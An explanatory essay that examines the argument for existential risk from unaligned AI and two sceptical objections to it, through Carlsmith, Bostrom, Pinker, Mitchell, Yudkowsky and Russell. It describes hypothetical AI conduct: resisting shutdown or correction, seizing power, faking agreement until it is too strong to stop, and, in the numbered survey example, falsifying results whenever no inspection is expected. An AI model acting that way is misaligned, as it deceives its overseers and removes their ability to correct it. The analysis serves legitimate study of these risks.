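# Two Objections to Existential Risk from Unaligned AI: That It Would Understand What We Want, and That It Is Imagined as a God

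## The argument for existential risk that the two objections attack

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that advanced AI systems will drive humanity extinct or permanently take away its control over its future. The idea dates back to at least 1965, when the computer scientist I. J. Good wrote that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design still better machines and leave human intelligence far behind. It reached a wide public in 2023, when hundreds of prominent people signed a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, according to Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025).

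Sceptics often raise one of two objections. One is that a machine clever enough to seize control from humanity would surely be clever enough to recognise what people want from it. The other is that the worry assumes an all-knowing, all-powerful machine, and that no such machine could exist. The objections apply to different steps of the argument for existential risk.

### The argument in five steps

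Joseph Carlsmith (2021) gives the fullest version of the argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy that sets out six premises. Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, reduces it to three: superhuman systems will probably be goal-directed, their goals will probably be bad, and the future will then very likely be bad too. The version below is between these two in length.

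1. People will build AI systems that are very capable and that make and carry out plans.
2. Some of these systems will pursue objectives that differ, in ways that matter, from what people intended.
3. Such systems will have reason to gain power and resources and to resist correction.
4. Some of them will succeed, to a point that humans cannot reverse.
5. The result will be an existential catastrophe.

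Carlsmith's third premise combines steps 2 and 3. It concerns the difficulty of building systems that will not be led to seek power by problems with their objectives. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) separates the steps into two claims, that some capable systems will develop goals at odds with human goals and that some of those systems will seek power. Separating them is useful because a critic may accept either claim and reject the other.

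Carlsmith gives each premise a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true, so the probability of the conclusion (by this route, at least) is the product of them all. He put about 65 percent on the first premise, that relevantly powerful systems will be feasible before 2070, so the total cannot be higher than that. His overall estimate was about 5 percent in April 2021, and he raised it to more than 10 percent in May 2022. He calls these numbers subjective and highly unstable, and they matter less than the argument's structure. A critic who shows that one premise is almost certainly false doesn't need to dispute the others, but a critic who only halves the probability of a premise still leaves half the risk.

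### How capable the systems have to be

Much of the literature states step 1 in terms of superintelligence. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) defined this as an intellect that is "much smarter than the best human brains" at nearly everything, from social skills and general wisdom to creative work in science. The definition leaves open what the intellect is made of and whether it is conscious. It excludes companies and the scientific community because, although they can do things no individual can, they are not intellects and perform much worse than one person in many fields. Bostrom's example is that nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. The definition compares a system with the best humans, so a system could meet it and still be ignorant of a great deal.

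Carlsmith sets a lower bar, with three conditions. A system has advanced capability if it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that confer real power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, or business and military strategy. It engages in agentic planning if it uses a model of the world to make plans that serve its objectives, and then carries them out. It has strategic awareness if that model represents with reasonable accuracy the effects of gaining or losing power over people. AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go, plans ahead but models only the board, so it fails the last condition.

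In 2021 Carlsmith thought that existing systems lacked planning, strategic awareness or both. Systems have since come considerably closer to his description. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes AI agents, which developers build by connecting a model to memory, a web browser and other tools so that it can plan and act with much less human oversight. Users often give these agents their goals in ordinary language.

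### What it means for the objective to be mistaken

Step 2 depends on the difference between the intended goal and the objective, both of which people call "the AI's goal" in everyday talk. The intended goal is what the designers or users wanted the system to pursue, whether or not they managed to express it. The objective is what the system's choices tend to bring about or score highly on. Calling it an objective doesn't imply that the system has feelings or desires. Brookings gives an example from a computer racing game. The intended goal was to win, but the developers rewarded the agent for accumulating points, assuming that points would track winning. Points became the objective, and the agent learned to go round in circles collecting them instead of hurrying to the finish.

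An unaligned AI is a system whose objective differs from the intended goal in ways that matter. The definition includes "in ways that matter" because nobody expects a perfect match. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, David Thorstad (2026) imagines a system that places slightly too much value on people drinking green tea. It is misaligned by a loose definition but threatens no one. The risk argument requires a far larger error, in which the system either gives much too little weight to the harm of disempowering humanity or values something else so highly that enough of it outweighs that harm.

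Thorstad illustrates such an error with an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. People ask a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible. Within hours it has read the entire biomedical literature, and within weeks it has induced tumours in every living person, because that is the fastest way to run the trials. The system is brilliant at medicine and logistics, but its objective omits nearly everything else that the people who asked for a cure cared about.

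In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) defines the orthogonality thesis as the claim that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go together with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. One of his examples is a machine whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines, and more intelligence would make that machine better at counting them.

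The thesis is about which combinations are possible, not how likely they are, so it plays a limited part in the argument. According to *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), it means that success in training a very capable system does not guarantee that the system will have any particular final goal, such as human welfare. Philosophers dispute whether a sufficiently intelligent agent would revise a foolish goal. Even if it would not, step 2 still requires an explanation of how a badly mistaken objective would get into a real system, which depends on how people build such systems.

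### How present systems get their behaviour

A large language model begins as a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of adjustable strength, known as weights. Developers train it to predict what comes next in an immense quantity of text from across the internet. When a prediction is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights to make a better one more likely. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. As the weights change, the network forms its own internal representations, without programmers specifying what it should notice about grammar, chemistry or human motives. The resulting base model has broad information about the world, including what people tend to want and what they object to, but this stage has rewarded only accurate prediction.

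Developers then train the base model further to make it useful. They may show it examples of good answers to imitate. They also use reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. The reward can be based on which kinds of output people prefer or, in fields such as mathematics and computer code, on a check that the answer is correct, such as running a program's tests. According to the same report, capability gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from this further training and from using more computation when the model is run, whereas earlier gains came mostly from making models larger.

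The early literature instead imagined that programmers would write an AI's goal themselves. In 2012 Bostrom considered a case in which designers engineer a system to stably pursue "a particular goal set by the programmers". The danger on this view is that the system will disregard anything the programmers forgot to include. Grace compares this to a child who draws a face from memory and leaves out the nose, a mistake that a network trained on faces very rarely makes. She suspects that writing down human values from memory seemed closer to the plan in 2009, when Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers on the risk, argued that omitting a single component of human values could ruin the result.

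Developers can still write down the goal they intend, but they no longer install that statement as the system's objective. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), in *Claude's Constitution*, describe at length the character and values that the AI company Anthropic wants its Claude models to have. (Carlsmith, one of the two lead authors, had written the six-premise argument five years earlier.) Anthropic uses this document to shape the training, and the model's behaviour is whatever the training produces. Anthropic concedes in it that the method is "still far from perfect" and that a given version of Claude could turn out to have harmful values. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* describes one way to bring the model closer to what the constitution intends, by training it on documents about the constitution together with fictional stories of AIs behaving well. The company reports progress from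 this but still calls the full alignment of highly intelligent models an unsolved problem.

A hand-written goal could go wrong because the author wrote something other than what they meant, whereas a trained system can go wrong because the network acquires an objective that doesn't match the behaviour that training rewarded. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares compare this process to natural selection on the page *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, in the online companion to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Humans never evolved a direct taste for nutritional value. They evolved taste buds that served their ancestors well enough but now lead people to like junk food.

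Thorstad collects several cases of small artificial systems going wrong in comparable ways. In some, the score is at fault. One agent, rewarded for keeping the number of visibly unwatered tomatoes low, learned to put a bucket over its head. In others, the score is sound but the training environment is misleading. An agent that learned to open chests with keys also acquired the goal of collecting keys, and where keys were plentiful it gathered them and ignored the chests. These cases show that an objective can drift away from the intended goal, but Thorstad points out that many of them involve very simple systems and that none comes close to the severity that step 2 requires.

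### From a mistaken objective to a catastrophe

Step 3 rests on instrumental convergence. Some things are useful across a very wide range of final goals and situations, and Bostrom concludes that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His list includes self-preservation, protection of one's current goals from change, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. A system whose only final goal is to calculate as many decimal places of pi as it can would produce more digits with more computers, and fewer if its operators switched it off or gave it a different goal. It therefore has a reason to acquire hardware and to resist both kinds of interference, although it values neither hardware nor its own survival for its own sake.

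Thorstad breaks Bostrom's statement into two claims, that certain things would help agents with many different goals and that agents are likely to pursue them. He adds a third claim that the risk argument requires, which is that agents will pursue these things to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity. He observes that money would help him with many of his own aims, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and the welfare of others. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) similarly argues that the general usefulness of self-preservation does not by itself show that systems would resist shutdown to a catastrophic extent.

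Step 3 therefore depends heavily on step 2. A system with roughly decent objectives would have the same uses for power as the pi calculator, but it would also have many reasons not to take power from other people. Those reasons disappear only if its objectives are badly mistaken, so an objection that defeats step 2 also greatly weakens step 3.

Step 4 concerns whether AI systems could take over, meaning gain control that humans cannot reverse. Grace describes a fast route and a slow one. AI systems might take over quickly through exceptional skill at technology and scheming, or through a cycle of self-improvement. They might also do so gradually, accumulating resources because they are better than people at acquiring them. Carlsmith does not assume that a single system takes over, and counts the combined effect of many. He expects this kind of failure to be harder to contain than an accident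 such as nuclear contamination, because a planning system that seeks power would work against the people trying to stop it.

Step 5 is less disputed, though some philosophers reject it. Thorstad mentions the view that humanity's artificial successors might be wiser and more numerous than humans. Neither objection depends on that view.

### Where each objection bears

The objection about understanding accepts step 1 and uses it to deny step 2. Its proponents can accept that the racing agent went round in circles, since that agent had no notion of what a race is. They reject the combination in Russell's story, where a system has mastered all of medicine but misses the point of curing people. In the terms of Carlsmith's chain, they hold that a system capable enough to be dangerous is very unlikely to have a badly mistaken objective.

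People who object that AI is imagined as a god deny step 4. They can concede that a system's objective might be dreadful, but reply that no system could have the power to impose it on all of humanity. Their objection also applies to step 1 when an author includes superintelligence there and describes it in extravagant terms. It is weaker against Carlsmith's version, which requires systems that outperform the best humans at certain tasks. Against that version, they have to show that even large numbers of such systems would lack that power.

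The two objections are slightly at odds, because one assumes great capability and the other questions it. A sceptic can still combine them by arguing that any system capable enough to take over would understand what people want, so a system that failed to understand could not take over. To answer this, a defender of the argument has to describe a system that understands what people want but pursues something else, or one with such uneven abilities that it could take over without understanding human wishes well.

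## The objection that a system able to seize control would understand what we want

Critics have made this objection since at least 2006, usually in answer to a story in which a machine receives a reasonable-sounding goal and does something monstrous with it. The wording has changed little, but critics mean different things by it, and some versions are much easier to defend than others.

### Hibbard and the tiny smiley faces

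In 2001 Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, proposed using reinforcement learning to build superintelligent machines whose motives would come from a hard-wired ability to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language. Yudkowsky used the proposal as an example of technical failure in a draft chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a book that Bostrom was editing. He asked how a neural network trained to tell smiling human faces from frowning ones would classify a tiny picture of a smiley face. If the network classed it with real smiles, a superintelligence that took its motives from the network could satisfy them by covering the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (Loosemore, 2014) quotes the published version, in which the AI "appears to work fine during development" and the catastrophe comes later,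 when the AI has become smarter than its programmers and has built its own nanotechnology.

In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) accused Yudkowsky of contradicting himself by assuming both that the AI is intelligent enough to control the galaxy and that it is "so unintelligent" that it can't tell a tiny smiley face from a human face. He added that even simple neural networks could learn that distinction, and he thought Yudkowsky must be well aware of this.

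Hibbard's case depends on an argument in his first message to Yudkowsky, in June 2006, that once people can build a superintelligence they will also be able to build a very good recogniser of human expressions. According to the fuller quotation in Yudkowsky's *Magical Categories*, this recogniser would be more accurate than any living person. Three days later, on a mailing list, Hibbard challenged the idea that reinforcement learning could succeed at intelligence but must fail at friendliness.

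He thinks the engineering techniques that make a machine capable could also make the part that supplies its motives accurate. He doesn't argue that a capable machine would notice its makers' wishes and decide to respect them. He describes reinforcement learning as a framework that separates an AI's motives from its means of acting on them, so he has no reason to think that better means would bring better motives. The contradiction he alleges arises only if the AI uses the same recogniser to understand the world and to decide what counts as success. Yudkowsky answered that people who argue this way imagine an AI that reads its own code and corrects the programmers' mistakes.

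### Pinker's brilliant and imbecilic machine

The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker brought the objection to a far larger audience in his book *Enlightenment Now* (2018). The relevant passage, also published by Popular Science as *We're told to fear robots*, discusses two kinds of AI disaster. In one, the machines want to dominate. Pinker replies that intelligence is the ability to find new means to a goal and that the goals themselves are "extraneous to the intelligence". He argues that humans like to dominate their rivals because natural selection is competitive, and that a designed machine need not share that desire. He had already written in Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015) that "being smart is not the same as wanting something".

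In the other kind of disaster, people give an AI a goal and it carries it out literally, regardless of what else it harms. An AI told to maintain the water level behind a dam floods a town. One told to make paper clips uses up all the matter it can reach, including human bodies. One told to maximise happiness puts everyone on a dopamine drip or, if it learned about happiness from pictures of smiling faces, fills the galaxy with smiley faces.

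Pinker calls these scenarios self-refuting because they depend on two premises he finds absurd. The first is that the designers would be gifted enough to build an omniscient and omnipotent AI, but foolish enough to give it control of the universe without testing it. The second is that the AI could work out how to transmute elements and rewire brains, yet be "so imbecilic that it would wreak havoc based on elementary blunders of misunderstanding". Against the second premise, he regards choosing the action that best satisfies conflicting goals and interpreting what a speaker means in context as part of intelligence, not as extras that an engineer might forget to install. He writes that a robot would respond to "Kill the light" by shooting the light only in a television comedy like *Get Smart*.

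The two abilities don't support his conclusion equally well. Interpreting a speaker in context depends on knowing about people, and a system that could talk its way into power would surely be good at it. But a system can balance conflicting goals only if it has those goals. An AI that aims both to hold the water level and to keep the townspeople alive will look for a plan that does both, and a cleverer AI will find a better plan. An AI with only the first aim faces no conflict, however clever it is. Pinker's own remark that goals are extraneous to intelligence implies that cleverness wouldn't give it the second aim.

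Pinker's later statements put more weight on the designers. *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019) repeats the passage almost word for word and adds an argument from the history of safety. Rates of death from industrial, domestic and transport accidents have fallen by more than 95 percent from their peaks, and he thinks it absurd to suppose that a society so careful would suddenly give untested machines control of the physical world. In a letter to the biologist Jerry Coyne, published in Why Evolution Is True's *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now* (2019), he conceded that a machine built only to make paper clips "might wreak havoc", but wrote that this is "exactly why no one would ever implement" one, and that even his food processor has a safety guard. ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?* quotes a remark that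 combines both lines of thought: a system that pursued one goal and was oblivious to every other would be "artificially stupid", and no technologically sophisticated society would invent it and give it power.

The concession that a single-minded paper-clip machine could wreak havoc means the scenario isn't self-refuting. The objection then depends on designers foreseeing the danger, testing for it and building in the other goals. That may be a good reason for optimism, but it assumes that developers can reliably give a system the goals they intend, which proponents of the risk argument dispute.

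In a 2023 email exchange, which Hanania published in *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence*, Pinker also objected to the way the case for existential risk is argued. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* includes an excerpt in which he complains of long chains of abstract reasoning that add "one dubious assumption after another". Carlsmith partly answers that complaint by giving each premise a separate probability, though Pinker could reply that the numbers are guesses.

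### Whether Pinker's critics treat him fairly

People who study existential risk fiercely criticized Pinker's chapter. One of them, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, complains in *Steven Pinker misleads systematically about existential risk* (2019) that Pinker has repeated the same misunderstandings since 2014, when Pinker wrote that AI dystopias project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. Häggström says that at a 2017 panel in Brussels, Pinker made an error that Häggström had tried to prevent minutes earlier by explaining the difference between final and instrumental goals.

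That complaint is fair. Pinker argues that only a creature shaped by evolution would want to take over, and he doesn't consider that power could be useful to a machine with almost any goal, as the instrumental convergence thesis holds. But the dam and paper clip examples involve no lust for power. Pinker treats them separately, and Häggström's post doesn't answer that part of the chapter. Häggström also sums up the chapter as claiming that existential risk research is silly and that its concerns deserve no attention. That is about right for Pinker's view of AI but too sweeping for the chapter as a whole, since Pinker calls nuclear war and climate change serious challenges and says that nobody can promise a cataclysm will never happen.

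Émile Torres, who then published as Phil Torres, focused on Pinker's use of sources and objected to his listing Stuart Russell among the AI researchers who do not share the fear. In his letter to Coyne, Pinker defended the listing by saying that Russell sees "reasons for optimism" and names five ways people will manage the risks. Torres has the stronger argument, because someone who thinks a danger is manageable still thinks it is a danger. According to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Stuart Russell on The Munk Debates* (2021), Russell later argued in a public debate that the pursuit of true AI is among the great existential risks of our time.

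Other charges against Pinker are weaker. He quotes the political economist Eric Zencey on the "seduction in apocalyptic thinking". *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker's Chapter "Existential Threats"* includes Zencey's complaint to Torres that the quotation is accurate but "taken completely out of context". Pinker answers that he borrowed an apt saying and never attributed a position to Zencey. The complaint has some merit, because a reader could easily take Zencey for an ally of Pinker's, but it has no bearing on whether a clever machine would misunderstand people. Häggström goes further and suggests that Pinker is not an honest scholar, but the disputes over Russell and Zencey show carelessness with other people's views, which is a lesser fault. Pinker protested that Torres's article in Salon offered no defence against his arguments about AI and only appealed to the authority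 of people who agree with Torres.

### Mitchell's climate example

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, raises this objection against Russell in her 2019 opinion piece *We shouldn't be scared by 'Superintelligent AI'*. In his book *Human Compatible*, Russell imagines a superintelligent climate control system that is told to return carbon dioxide to preindustrial levels and "believes the solution is to reduce the human population to zero". Mitchell points out that Russell's view builds on Bostrom's, and that Bostrom's definition of superintelligence includes "general wisdom and social skills". Russell's machine would therefore far surpass every human in these respects and still lack humanlike common sense. A machine with unrivalled social skills would be very unlikely to miss that people who ask for a stable climate want to be alive to enjoy it.

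She then makes the larger claim that a generally intelligent machine would develop its objectives along with its intelligence, as it lived in human society, rather than receive them from outside. Its pursuit of them would be tempered by "common sense, values and social judgment without which general intelligence cannot exist". This follows from her theory that human intelligence is an integrated whole, which she believes but says she cannot prove.

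Mitchell accepts that machines can misread instructions. Her 2022 Quanta Magazine column, *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?*, describes a programmer who connected a Roomba vacuum cleaner to a neural network that rewarded speed and penalised collisions of the front bumper. The Roomba started driving backwards. She thinks machines do not yet grasp humanlike concepts, and doubts that a system could surpass humans at every cognitive task without them. The Roomba doesn't contradict her position, because it was far too limited to threaten anyone.

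*Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates* reports that Mitchell, who debated against Russell in 2021, argued that a truly intelligent machine would understand what people really mean by incomplete instructions. In her view, it would be a mistake to credit a machine with superhuman intelligence if it burned up all the energy in the universe to complete some simple task. The account suggests that the two debaters meant different things by "intelligent". Russell meant a capacity to influence the future flexibly in the service of many possible goals, while Mitchell meant something closer to being friendly or helpful.

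If that is what Mitchell meant, her objection is nearly true by definition, but a machine that can outmanoeuvre everyone on Earth is just as dangerous if people don't call it intelligent.

In June 2023 Mitchell took part in another Munk Debate, on whether AI research and development poses an existential threat. She called the objection by its best-known name, "the fallacy of dumb superintelligence", a phrase that Loosemore appears to have coined by 2012. *The (partial) fallacy of dumb superintelligence* quotes her explanation that the fallacy is to think a machine could be "smarter than humans in all respects" and still have no common-sense understanding of humans, such as why they asked it to fix climate change. This claim is more modest than her 2019 one, since it covers only what the machine would understand, not what it would value.

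### The argument premise by premise

Put as a series of steps, the objection runs roughly as follows.

1. To take over, a system would need broad intelligence, including a good model of people.
2. A system with a good model of people would know what its makers meant by the goal they gave it.
3. A system that knew what its makers meant would do it.
4. So a system able to take over would not act disastrously against its makers' intentions.

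The conclusion follows if the premises are true, but it does not rule out harm from AI whose makers intend it. Mitchell accepts this limit. In an interview with The Hub (2023) before the second debate, she called deliberate misuse of AI by bad actors the other side's only plausible scenario, but doubted that even this could destroy humanity.

Premise 1 is plausible because a system trying to take control would have to predict how people would respond, win some of them over and hide its plans from others. Pinker argues that an AI without human cooperation would remain a "brain in a vat", which indirectly supports the premise, since winning cooperation usually takes some understanding of people. But the premise is more secure for some versions of the risk argument than for others. Bostrom's superintelligence has superhuman social skills by definition, while a system could meet Carlsmith's less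 demanding standard by being superb at hacking and engineering but mediocre at understanding people.

The objection needs the system to know only that its makers don't want to be killed, drugged or turned into paper clips, and a very ordinary model of people would include that. Premise 2 may look doubtful where human wishes are hard to pin down, but the objection doesn't depend on those cases. Mitchell gives the example of truthfulness. People want AI systems to be truthful, but they sometimes want them to hold back to protect someone's privacy, avoid an insult or keep a person safe. In such cases the makers may not have settled what they want, so the system may have nothing definite to know.

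Here the objection is right about some of the early thought experiments, which described machines that were both immensely powerful and hopelessly literal. Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm, in a 2012 paper that Loosemore quotes, compared a superintelligence to a "Golem Genie" that has unprecedented power to reshape reality but recognises only precise specifications of rules and values. The climate system in Russell's example "believes" that removing people is the solution, as though it had misunderstood the assignment. These examples don't work as stories about a machine that misunderstands a request, because a machine with the powers they describe would understand it at once. Repairing them requires saying that the AI knows what people meant and floods the town anyway. Whether that is believable depends on premise 3.

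### Knowing, complying and having decent values

People who raise the objection often conflate three claims: that a system able to take over would know what people want, that this knowledge would lead it to comply, and that intelligence of this kind comes with decent values. Hibbard, Pinker and Mitchell all assert the first claim but differ on the other two.

Hibbard expects accurate recognition of human happiness to guide the machine's behaviour because engineers will have built it into the machine's motives. He doesn't say that knowledge alone would produce compliance. If the engineers do this badly, nothing in his argument implies that the machine will correct their mistake.

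Pinker holds that goals are separate from intelligence, so he rejects the claim that intelligence comes with decent values. He therefore needs another reason to expect a machine to comply. When he attributes the havoc to "elementary blunders of misunderstanding", he assumes that a machine that avoided the blunders would also avoid the havoc. That is true only of a machine already trying to do what people want, and in his letter to Coyne he relies on the designers' good sense to ensure this. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who argued on Mitchell's side in 2023, relies on designers more openly. He told The Hub that people will build machines to be subservient, and that if they cannot make such machines safe, they will not build them.

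Of the three, only Mitchell asserts that general intelligence comes with values and social judgment. If she is right, engineers would have to do much less to make premise 3 true. But a machine that developed values through its own upbringing might not share its makers' values, and even people who grow up in the same society disagree bitterly about what matters. Her 2023 statement about dumb superintelligence doesn't mention values, so it supports premise 2 but not premise 3.

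Defenders of the risk argument direct their reply at this step from knowing to complying. *The (partial) fallacy of dumb superintelligence* grants that Mitchell's intuition has some merit, but insists that understanding what people mean does not make a system want to do it. *Munk AI debate confusions and possible cruxes* makes the same point about her use of "common sense", which covers both facts, such as that mice are smaller than elephants, and norms, such as that it is wrong to murder a friend and take his belongings. A system could know both and still have no motive to follow the norms. Conitzer, in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, likewise distinguishes whether a superintelligent AI would want to follow instructions from how hard it is to instruct it sensibly.

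## The reply that knowing what people want is different from pursuing it

The best-known versions of this reply date from before large language models were in wide use, and most are about a program whose goal somebody wrote by hand.

### Why nothing inside the program reads it charitably

In Yudkowsky's post *Ghosts in the Machine*, a novice writes a program to add up the price of some apples and carrots, but puts the lines that print the totals before the lines that compute them. When he hears that this can't work, he answers that the right solution is obvious, so the computer should reorder the lines. Yudkowsky thinks people make the same mistake about AI when they picture programming as giving orders to a little ghost in the machine, which looks them over and decides what to do with them. But "the program is the AI", so any judgement the machine applies to its instructions has to come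 from the program too.

In his 2011 paper *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky used this point against Hibbard, who had accused him of imagining an AI that was brilliant but couldn't recognise a smiley face. Loosemore quotes the main passages. Yudkowsky argues that even a million labelled pictures might not teach a network to exclude microscopic smiley faces if none of the pictures showed one. Excluding them wouldn't help much, he adds, since the system would then turn all available matter into smiling human faces. In both cases the system is maximising the network's output, and it has no other instruction to misread.

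The obvious repair is to add an instruction to do what the programmers mean. Yudkowsky agreed that code comparing the goal with the programmers' stated intentions would be an extremely good idea, but someone has to write that code and can get it wrong too. For example, if it directs the system to maximise the programmers' satisfaction with the code, rewiring their brains might produce more satisfaction than any change to the code.

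Loosemore finds this odd, because a system that has to check with its programmers before it acts would have to ask them before it rewired them. He has a point, though the two men are describing different designs. If the system needs its programmers' consent for every plan, it can't operate on their brains without asking. If it is built to maximise their satisfaction, surgery is one more way to do that. Yudkowsky's objection works well against the second design. Against the first, he can say only that somebody must still define what counts as a plan, as asking and as consent. That is true, but it means the instruction is hard to write, not that the attempt is hopeless.

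### The genie and the forced smile

Rob Bensinger gave the reply its slogan in the title of a 2013 essay, "The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care". He imagines someone who asks a superintelligence to fulfil their values and ends up wailing in a heap of ashes. The wisher concludes that this disaster is impossible, because a superintelligence can't be too stupid to understand the wish or too weak to grant it, and nobody built this one to hate. The wisher overlooks the possibility that the machine may have understood the wish perfectly while pursuing something else.

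Bensinger also argues that programmers can't rely on telling the machine to do what people mean and leaving its intelligence to work out the details, because they have to build that instruction into an early version that doesn't yet understand it. A later version could explain how they should have written it, but by then it has whatever objective the early version passed on. Bensinger adds that writing good software and working out what people value are different skills, so an AI could improve itself a long way before it became any good at moral psychology. The argument assumes that a system gets its objective before it understands people. That was a natural assumption about a program that starts from nothing, but it is much less natural for one that learns language first.

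In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) called it perverse instantiation when an AI satisfies the letter of a goal in a way that the people who set it would reject. The idea is ancient, and *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, mentions King Midas and the genies of folklore. Those genies often twist a wish out of spite, but Bostrom's AI simply takes the most effective route to its goal.

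John Danaher goes through several of Bostrom's examples for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. Programmers give an AI the goal of making people smile, expecting it to tell jokes, and it paralyses their facial muscles into a permanent grin. They forbid it to interfere with the muscles, so it stimulates the part of the brain that controls them. They change the goal to making people happy, and it puts electrodes in their pleasure centres. Bostrom then considers the objection that a superintelligence must know that nobody wanted this. He concedes that it may know, but says that because its final goal is to make people happy, it will "care about what we meant only instrumentally". It might find out what the programmers meant in order to fake agreement with them until it was too strong for them to stop. People still argue about how to read the concession, but the passage clearly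 distinguishes understanding what people want from being motivated to do it.

Danaher notes that this kind of reasoning has "significant epistemic costs". One is that if good behaviour may be a pretence, a long record of it is weak evidence that a system is safe, and it becomes hard to say what would be strong evidence.

A participant in the reading group raised a different objection. Suppose an AI's goal is to make ten paper clips and then stop, without killing anyone or preventing the world from going on as usual. Any perverse way of doing this would violate the second half of the goal, and there is no reason to expect an AI that couldn't understand that half to understand "make ten paper clips". This is a good objection if the English sentence becomes the objective. But if programmers have to translate the sentence into code, the second half is much harder, because the world's going on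 as usual is much harder to define than a paper clip.

### Russell's answer to Brooks

Russell puts the reply in more general terms in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019). In what he calls the standard model of AI, a machine pursues a fixed objective that people specify. He argues that people can't specify it completely and correctly, and that a machine pursuing an incorrect objective with superhuman ability could cause global harm. He sees an early case in social media algorithms that learned to increase clicks by manipulating users' preferences.

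The roboticist Rodney Brooks had said a program couldn't be smart enough to subvert human society in pursuit of goals humans gave it "without understanding the ways in which it was causing problems" for them. Russell doesn't dispute that the program would understand this. He argues that if the best plan for reaching the stated goal causes problems for people, those problems must involve things they value but left out of the goal. The machine may be well aware of the problems, but "they are none of its concern". He compares it to a self-driving car, which doesn't start refusing addresses divisible by 17 as it becomes a better driver.

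Russell says that such behaviour is not only possible but inevitable, given how Brooks sets up the case. He is right, but only because Brooks has already supposed that the best plan for the goal harms people. Russell's answer shows that the AI's understanding of what people want wouldn't protect them in that situation, but not how often developers will end up in it.

### An example with numbers

The common core of these arguments is easiest to see in the standard theory of rational choice. An agent considers its available actions, predicts the possible outcomes of each, and scores the outcomes with a utility function U. It then picks the action *a* with the highest expected score:

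EU(*a*) = Σ P(*s* | *a*) × U(*s*)

Here P(*s* | *a*) is the probability the agent assigns to outcome *s* if it does *a*, and the sum runs over all outcomes. Suppose its makers care about a different function, V. The agent's knowledge of V is knowledge about the world, so it can affect the probabilities, but it doesn't replace U in the formula.

Suppose a company puts an agent in charge of customer service and scores it by a satisfaction survey. The agent can raise its score by improving the service or by falsifying the survey.

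| Action | U (the agent's objective) | V (what the makers care about) |
|---|---|---|
| Improve the service | 70 | 70 |
| Falsify the survey | 100 | 0 |

An agent that maximises U falsifies the survey, because 100 is more than 70. If it learns the V column exactly, it still falsifies the survey, because the U column hasn't changed.

Knowing V can still change what the agent does, as Bostrom describes. The agent can infer that its makers would be furious and cancel the results if they discovered the forgery. If being caught reduces its score to 0 and has probability *q*, falsifying has an expected score of 100 × (1 − *q*), which is more than 70 only if *q* is below 30 percent. The agent will therefore behave well if it expects inspectors and falsify if it sees an easy way to hide the forgery, and understanding its makers better helps it tell which situation it is in.

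The agent could instead try to do what its makers want while being unsure what that is. It gives probability *p* to their wanting U and 1 − *p* to their wanting V. Improving the service is worth 70 either way. Falsifying the survey is worth 100*p*, so the agent does it only if *p* is above 0.7.

Evidence about what its makers meant changes what this agent does, even when nobody is watching. Suppose it starts at *p* = 0.8 and is about to falsify the survey. Then a manager remarks that the point of the survey was to find out whether customers were happy. If the agent judges that remark four times as likely from people who want V as from people who want U, *p* falls to 0.5. Falsifying is now worth 50, so the agent improves the service instead.

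The size of the possible harm matters too. If falsifying scored −1,000 on V instead of 0, the agent would have to be more than 97 percent sure that its makers wanted U before it went ahead. (This assumes that U and V share a common scale, which somebody has to choose.)

### Machines that are unsure of their objective

Russell proposes building this kind of uncertainty into machines. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) set out his three principles in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences, it is uncertain at first what they are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour. Researchers call models based on these principles assistance games.

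*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Russell and colleagues, 2016) analyses a very simple game between a robot and a human. The robot is considering an action but doesn't know its value to the human. It can act at once and bypass the human, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or announce the action and wait while the human decides whether to allow it or press the off switch.

If the robot thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the action is worth 10 to the human and a 40 percent chance that it is worth −10, acting at once is worth 6 − 4 = 2 on average. Waiting is worth 6, because a rational human allows the action when it is good and switches the robot off when it is bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, with a rational human, waiting is never worse than the other options and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. By its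 own standard, such a robot loses nothing by being switched off, since the human does it only when the action would have been a mistake.

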